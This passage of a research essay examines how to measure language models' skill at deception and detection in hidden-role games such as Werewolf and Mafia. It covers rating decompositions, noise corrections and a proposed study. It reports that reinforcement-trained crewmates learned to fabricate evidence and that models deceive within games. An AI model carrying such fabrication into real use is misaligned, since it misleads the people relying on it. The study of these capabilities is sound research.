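If three crewmates give the true impostor probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%, B is 1.2. A message that raises each probability by 10 percentage points brings B to 1.5, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.3. Impostors trained on the same quantity with the sign reversed, so an impostor whose message had the same effect would receive a reward of -0.3.

Crewmates trained in both listening and speaking won twice as often as those trained only on wins and tasks. Most of the gain came from listening. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the speaking reward added relatively little because learning to listen had already improved the crewmates' speech, since they often shared their suspicions without being rewarded for it. Detection and disclosure may therefore be more closely linked than they seemed in Mini-Mafia.

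When Sarkar and colleagues took a model that had already learned to identify impostors and trained it only on wins and tasks, it soon went back to voting at random.

The fully trained crewmates often made up evidence against the real impostor. They were rewarded when a message moved others' beliefs towards the truth, even if the message itself was false. Impostors also need to invent evidence that others believe, so this is the clearest sign in these experiments that training for an honest role can build a deceptive skill. But the impostors were trained separately, so it is unclear whether a trained crewmate would make a better impostor.

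The same question remains open for the small model that Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned to play a crewmate in Minecraft, because they tested its versions only as crewmates and deliberately avoided training any model to deceive better. Even within the crewmate role, two skills improved largely separately. Imitating winning crewmates mainly raised the model's win rate, and imitating correct votes mainly improved its detection. A version trained on both sets of examples fell in between. Against impostors running on Qwen3.5-27B, it won 38% of its matches and voted out 28% of the impostors.

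Training one model in every role doesn't answer the question either. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by playing both sides of Werewolf, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The increase may have come from practice as a werewolf, practice as a villager, or both.

### Testing whether skill carries over

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model only as a werewolf and another only as a villager, then have each play the other role. A third copy could train on an unrelated game such as chess, to show how much of any improvement comes from getting used to long games and strict formats. All three would need to face opponents that none had met in training.

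If reasoning about other players' knowledge is the shared ability, each Werewolf copy should improve at the role it did not practise by more than the chess copy does. If persuasion is the shared ability, the copy trained as a werewolf should improve more as a seer than as an ordinary villager. If the roles share only general capability, most of each Werewolf copy's improvement should be in the role it practised.

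A positive result would be more informative than a negative one, because reinforcement learning often teaches narrow habits, such as refusing to confess after losing a vote. These habits can raise a win rate without changing the abilities that make one model better than another.

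## How can role-specific skill be measured apart from general ability?

Changing the rules of a game can make the same model look like a specialist in honest roles or an all-rounder. With Gemini 3 Pro in every seat, Game Arena's rule changes cut the villagers' win rate at Werewolf from 73.4% to 56.7%. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tested two intermediate sets of rules. Stopping doctors from protecting themselves barely changed the win rate, which was 72.4%. Most of the drop, to 60.6%, came when tied votes also no longer eliminated anyone and players spoke and voted in a fixed order.

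On an Elo scale, the villagers' advantage fell from 176 points to 47, even though the model stayed the same. To measure role-specific skill, we have to remove the advantage the rules give a role and then the model's general strength.

### Comparing a model with its own average

A simple way to remove general strength is to compare a model's record in one role with its record in the others. *MINDGAMES* (2026) does this for a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. One of the games was Secret Mafia, with two mafiosi, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers. If w is an agent's win rate in a role, its role advantage is

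A = w − (its average win rate across all roles).

Suppose an agent wins 70% of its games as a mafioso and 40% in each of the other three roles. Its average is 47.5%, so its role advantage as a mafioso is 22.5 points. This doesn't show a talent for deception if a typical agent wins 65% as a mafioso and 35% in each of the other roles, because the typical agent then has the same role advantage. The first agent is 5 points better than the typical one in every role.

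This problem arose in Secret Mafia, where agents consistently had a positive advantage as mafiosi and tended to have a negative one in the other roles. The formula removes an agent's overall strength but not the advantage of the role itself. A role-conditioned rating removes the role's advantage by comparing agents within a role, but it still gives a strong agent a high rating in every role.

Percentages also understate differences near the top of the scale. One team in the competition raised its villagers' win rate from 16% to 60%, while its mafiosi stayed between 88% and 96%. The mafiosi's range is only 8 percentage points but about 200 Elo points. Converting win rates to Elo or log-odds before subtracting them is therefore better.

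Errors by other players caused a more basic problem. In the final stage, 50.3% of Secret Mafia games contained at least one invalid action. The top-ranked small-model agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12. Games that end before anyone has had to deceive provide little evidence about deception, whatever formula is used to score them.

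### Splitting a rating into parts

An additive model removes both the role's advantage and the model's overall strength. It treats a model's rating in a role as a sum:

R = μ + g + ρ + s.

Here μ is the average of all the ratings, g is how strong the model is across roles, ρ is how much the role raises or lowers every model's rating, and s is what is left for this model in this role. In a single set of ratings, s contains both role-specific skill and luck.

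In 2025, Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, published separate ratings for how well seven models play wolves and villagers in the game Werewolf. Its version has two wolves and four villagers, including a seer and a witch, and the players elect a mayor who breaks ties. One model played the wolves and another played the villagers, with ten matches for each pair of models. The models averaged 1151 as wolves and 1249 as villagers.

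Subtracting those averages removes μ and ρ. GPT-5 is then 357 points above average as a wolf and 227 above as a villager. Its overall strength, g, is the average of the two, +292. Its lean towards the wolf role is half the difference, +65. The table shows this calculation for all seven models.

| Model | Wolf rating | Villager rating | Wolf, centred | Villager, centred | Overall strength | Lean towards wolf |
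|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 | +357 | +227 | +292 | +65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 | +12 | +111 | +62 | −50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 | −48 | +24 | −12 | −36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 1274 | −74 | +25 | −25 | −50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 1239 | −44 | −10 | −27 | −17 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 | +17 | −158 | −71 | +88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1030 | −220 | −219 | −220 | 0 |

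Centring changes how far each model seems to lean toward one role. GPT-OSS-120B's villager rating is 99 points higher than its wolf rating, but both are equally far below the average for their role, so it has no lean. GPT-5's two raw ratings are almost the same, but it is stronger as a wolf relative to the other models. Centring halves Gemini 2.5 Pro's 197-point gap, leaving a lean no larger than Qwen3-235B's, although Foaster describes Gemini as the clearest defensive specialist.

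Overall strength accounts for 89% of the variation in the centred ratings, and the leans account for the other 11%. Much of that 11% is probably luck. If each pair of models split its ten matches evenly between the roles, every model played 30 matches as wolves and 30 as villagers. A rating from 30 matches against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 63 Elo points, which gives each lean a standard error of about 45. Luck alone would then produce around two-thirds of the variation in the leans. Only Kimi-K2's lean is about two standard errors from zero, and among seven models the chance of at least one lean that large by luck is roughly one in four.

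The leans also depend on which models we include. Foaster rates three more models, and centring on all ten would move every lean about 7 points towards the villagers. Also, g measures only a model's strength at Foaster's version of Werewolf, which isn't necessarily its general capability. A model that is unusually good at both sides of Werewolf but ordinary at everything else would still get a high g.

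### Letting the roles compete

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues based their main Werewolf ratings on a more elaborate method, game-theoretic evaluation, which Siqi Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025. It treats the evaluation itself as a hypothetical game, analyzed after the real games are over.

The method starts with v(m, r), the win rate of model m in role r. Three imaginary players then make choices. Player A picks a model, player B picks a model, and a third player picks a role. Their payoffs are:

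- A receives v(A's model, role) − v(B's model, role).
- B receives the same amount with the sign reversed.
- The role player receives the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead.

Suppose A's model wins 60% of its games as a werewolf and 52% as a villager, while B's model wins 45% and 50%. The role player gets 15 points for choosing werewolf and 2 for choosing villager, so it tends to choose roles in which the models clearly differ.

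The next step is to find a correlated equilibrium, which assigns a probability to every combination of two models and a role such that no player could do better by departing from the choices drawn for it. There are usually many such equilibria, so the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. This keeps one unusual role from determining the ratings. A model's rating is its average margin across the opponents and roles drawn from this equilibrium.

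On this scale, the best model should score about zero and the rest below it. A and B choose from the same models and have opposite payoffs, so each has an expected payoff of zero. If any model averaged well above zero against the equilibrium, A could gain by always picking it, and the strategies would not be in equilibrium. In the published results, Gemini 3 Pro scores +0.10% and GPT-5 mini scores −6.78%.

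Game-theoretic evaluation improves modestly on Elo. An ordinary average over games would give the villager role half of the weight because four of the eight seats are villagers. Game-theoretic evaluation instead gives more weight to roles that separate the models. It ranks the eight models in the same order as Elo does, but with tighter confidence intervals. Elo rates Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 at 124 and 122, which is effectively a tie. Their game-theoretic ratings are −0.36% and −1.12%, though their confidence intervals still overlap slightly.

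The method is also meant to discount noisy results. Before solving for the equilibrium, it replaces each difference in win rates with the probability that A's model is really better than B's. But the paper's formula uses the standard deviation of a single game, √(v(1 − v)), which doesn't shrink with more games. If the code does the same, it treats a seer's win rate from about 3,900 games as no less certain than a villager's from about 15,700.

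The final rating is less useful for measuring role-specific skill than the role-by-role win rates it is based on. A strong model beats others in every role, so its contributions can all be positive even if it doesn't specialise. We would still have to subtract the model's average contribution across roles, as in the additive model. Game Arena also used mixed teams, in which one villager has less influence than one werewolf, so the differences between villagers would look too small.

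### Changing one player and keeping the rest

Much of the uncertainty in a team game comes from the other players. Testing each model in the same seat, with the same teammates and opponents, removes some of it. If the village then wins more often with one model as the villager than with another, the difference must come from the models or from luck.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues approximate this with what they call a substitution index. For every group of models that shared a role, they calculate V, the group's average win rate. To compare models a and b, they take each group C that contains a, swap in b, and average

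V(C) − V(C with b in place of a).

As printed, the index is positive when the group did better with a, although the paper explains it the opposite way. The larger limitation is that the index holds constant only the other players in the same role, so a pair of werewolves may have faced different villagers in different games. The seer and the doctor have nobody else in their role, so for them the index is just the difference between two win rates.

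*MINDGAMES* provides a stricter version with four frozen reference agents for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 96 games with them, and their ratings never change. With the game's normal mix of roles, the new agent would be a mafioso in about 32 games, a villager in 32, and a doctor and a detective in 16 each. The 96 games may be enough for an overall rating, but the standard error of a role's win rate would be about 9 percentage points with 32 games and 12.5 with 16. The reference agents also come from the division for models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. A frontier model might beat them so often in every role that the results wouldn't show its strengths and weaknesses.

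A model may look good in a role only because it suits one set of co-players. Testing it with several sets of different strengths reduces this risk. In Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente had each model play alongside five fixed pairs and averaged the results.

Researchers could also borrow a technique from Game Arena's poker matches. Two models play every series of 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, so neither can win just by getting better cards. A Werewolf tournament could use the same role assignments, player names and speaking order for every model. This would remove less luck than in poker, since the conversation would still differ each time, but it would add no expense.

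### Using an outside measure of capability

None of these methods can tell general capability from a talent for hidden-role games. For that we need a measure from outside the game, such as Epoch AI's index. We can fit a separate line for each role,

R = a + b × C + e,

where C is the model's score on the index and e is the residual, the gap between the model's actual rating and the rating that its capability predicts. A positive residual as a werewolf means that the model deceives better than models of its general capability usually do, or that it was lucky.

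Residuals can be large. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash have nearly the same index score, so any plausible regression line would predict similar results for them, but their crewmate win rates in the Minecraft tournament differed by 59 percentage points.

The residuals also help answer why the roles correlate. If capability correlates at rD with the deceptive role and rH with the honest one, it produces a correlation of rD × rH between them. To account for all of the tournament's observed 0.71, it would have to correlate at about 0.84 with both roles. The correlation that remains after removing capability is

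(r − rD × rH) / √((1 − rD²)(1 − rH²)).

If capability correlated at 0.7 with each role, for example, the remaining correlation between the two roles would be 0.43. The same models would tend to do better in both roles than their capability predicts, which would suggest that the roles share some ability beyond general capability.

An imperfect index can create a correlation like this even when there is no other shared ability. Suppose true capability explained the whole 0.71, but the index correlated at only 0.9 with true capability. Removing the index would leave some capability in both residuals, which would then correlate at about 0.32.

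A narrow measure of general ability is a worse baseline than a broad one. When Game Arena's chess ratings are used to predict its Werewolf ratings, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 50 Elo points above its prediction, the largest positive residual of the eight models. This gap mostly reflects its poor chess rather than unusual skill at Werewolf.

### Correcting for noise

Luck lowers the correlation between two records, so an observed correlation is usually an underestimate. A win rate of around 50% over 96 matches has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/96), or about 5 percentage points. Whether that matters depends on how far apart the models are. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that isn't luck:

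reliability = 1 − (standard error / standard deviation)².

In the tournament by Ahn and colleagues, impostor win rates had a standard deviation of 11.0 points and a typical standard error of 5.0, which gives a reliability of about 0.80. Crewmate win rates were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 22.5 and a standard error of 4.6, so their reliability was about 0.96. To estimate the correlation without luck, we divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

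0.71/√(0.80 × 0.96) = 0.81.

The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. Applying it to the ends of the original interval, 0.23 and 0.91, gives a range from 0.26 to the maximum of 1. The correction accounts for luck in individual matches, but not for the uncertainty from having only twelve models.

The answer also depends on what we count as noise. The crewmates used two harnesses, and the models' crewmate records with them correlated at only 0.47. Their impostor records against those two kinds of crew correlated at 0.77. If h is the correlation between two halves of a record, the reliability of the whole is 2h/(1 + h). This gives 0.64 for crewmates and 0.87 for impostors, and the corrected correlation becomes

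0.71/√(0.87 × 0.64) = 0.95.

If we treat the choice of harness as incidental, the two roles look almost like one ability. If we want to know how models perform with those particular harnesses, 0.81 is the better estimate. The first approach gives a higher figure, but that figure is less certain because it relies on a correlation of 0.47 calculated from only twelve models.

### Measures that don't depend on winning

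Even a better win-rate model can't show whether an impostor won by lying well or by moving around the map well, so some researchers score deception and detection directly.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues) scores every statement in a game of Werewolf. The speaker privately reports whether the statement was honest, and all the other players rate how deceptive it seemed. The method sorts deceptive statements into omission, distortion, fabrication and misdirection, and keeps a running suspicion score for each player that moves part of the way towards each new judgement. A model can therefore have separate scores for producing and detecting deception, regardless of who wins.

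In 100 games with 7,230 statements, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. Other players' average suspicion of them rose from about 52% to over 60% as the games went on, while suspicion of villagers and doctors settled at 44% to 46%. So the players learned something from the discussion, but not much.

The figures for individual statements are harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues report that 71% to 73% of accusations were correct, but overall accuracy was only about 52%. Both figures can describe the same statements only if at least 48% of those statements were deceptive. That seems unlikely, given that even werewolves, who have the most to hide, deceived in only 31% of their turns. The figures probably reflect different definitions of deception or different sets of statements.

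Self-reports are also a weak basis for measuring skill. A model may not recognise its own misleading remark as deceptive, or may not admit that it is. The share of turns in which a werewolf deceives measures its propensity to deceive, not its skill at deceiving.

A fixed detector can measure how well players deceive without relying on self-reports. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4o play every role in 35 games of Mafia, each with two mafiosi among ten players. They then gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts, without the players' roles, and asked it to name the two mafiosi. They did the same with 28 games that people had played online. Because the detector is the same each time, lower accuracy should mean that the mafiosi hid their roles better.

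The detector read a transcript of each game up to the end of each day, 111 from the GPT-4o games and 87 from the human games. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one mafioso | 52.3 | 58.6 |
| Expected from random guesses | 37.8 | 40.3 |
| Found both | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| Expected from random guesses | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Kao and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. Even if all the transcripts were independent, chance could shift the 6-point difference in the first row by about 14 points either way, and they aren't independent, because many are longer versions of the same game. The pattern also reversed on the fourth day, when the detector found at least one mafioso in 78% of GPT-4o games and 62.5% of human games, though that day had only nine GPT-4o games and eight human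 games.

The transcripts also differ greatly in length, averaging about 29,500 words for GPT-4o games and about 430 for human games. Useful clues may be harder to detect in so much text, or the detector may be less accurate on one kind of conversation than the other. The transcripts also included the other players' accusations and votes, which the detector cited in its explanations. A mafioso could therefore be easy to detect because it lied carelessly or because a skilled villager had already caught it.

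The method would be more informative for comparing models with each other. If each model played the mafioso with the same other players, the transcripts would be of similar length and the villagers would be equally skilled. Using several detectors from different developers would reduce the risk that one fails to recognize the style of its own model family.

Foaster's "manipulation success" shows why these measures need a baseline too. It is the share of days on which the village votes out one of its own when a given model plays the wolves. On the first day, GPT-5's wolves managed this 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60%, Kimi-K2's 53% and GPT-OSS-120B's 14%. But most players are villagers, so eliminating someone at random would remove a villager 60% of the time if the wolves had killed someone in the night and 67% if they hadn't. By that standard, only GPT-5 clearly misled the village,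 and several other models' wolves did worse than chance.

In some games, Foaster also asked villagers after each message how willing they were to vote for a particular player. In one game, after a villager called Bob explained why he would vote for Nina, a wolf, Hugo's willingness to vote for her rose from 73% to 85% and Liam's from 70% to 80%. This seems the most promising of these measures because it scores deceivers and honest speakers in the same way, by how far each message moved the listeners and whether it moved them towards the truth.

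### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would need many more models than any tournament so far. If the total number of games is fixed, it is better to test more models with fewer games each. Suppose models of equal capability differ in a role by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 30 models and 400 games per role, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62 between residuals. With 60 models and 200 games per role, which is the same total, it would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.53.

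The 60 models should come from as many developers as possible and cover Epoch AI's index evenly, from about 125 to the current frontier. Each should first play practice games as a villager, and the study should exclude any model that often forfeits or breaks the format.

Two games with matching roles would be enough to measure role-specific skill apart from general ability. Werewolf's werewolf, seer and ordinary villager correspond to Mini-Mafia's mafioso, detective and villager. Mini-Mafia isolates each skill, while Werewolf tests whether a model can maintain a story over several in-game days.

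Each model would take one seat, and the same reference models, of at least two strengths, would fill the others. All 60 models would play the same role assignments and speaking orders. One villager has little influence in an eight-player game, so each model needs about 400 games as a Werewolf villager and 200 in every other role in either game. That makes 48,000 games of Werewolf and 36,000 of Mini-Mafia. The total of 84,000 is below the 90,720 rounds that Fu ran with nine models. A smaller set of games in which one model fills a whole team would show whether the results depend on each model having only one seat.

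Researchers should run half of the games on a second harness to measure how much of a model's record depends on the harness. They should state plainly in the prompts that all players have agreed to lying as part of the game, and record how often each model tries to deceive. They should also ask listeners for their suspicions before and after every message.

Removing general capability from every score would leave six residuals for each model, one for each role in each game. If these were almost unrelated, the correlation between roles would come mainly from general capability. If a model's werewolf residual predicted its mafioso residual no better than it predicted its villager residual, the explanation would probably be an ability that helps in every role. Role-specific skill would make the werewolf and mafioso residuals correlate more strongly with each other than with the villager residuals.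 Comparing them with the seer and detective residuals would show whether the deceivers share a skill at deception or just persuasiveness, because the seer and the detective also have to persuade but don't need to mislead anyone about who the wolves or mafiosi are.
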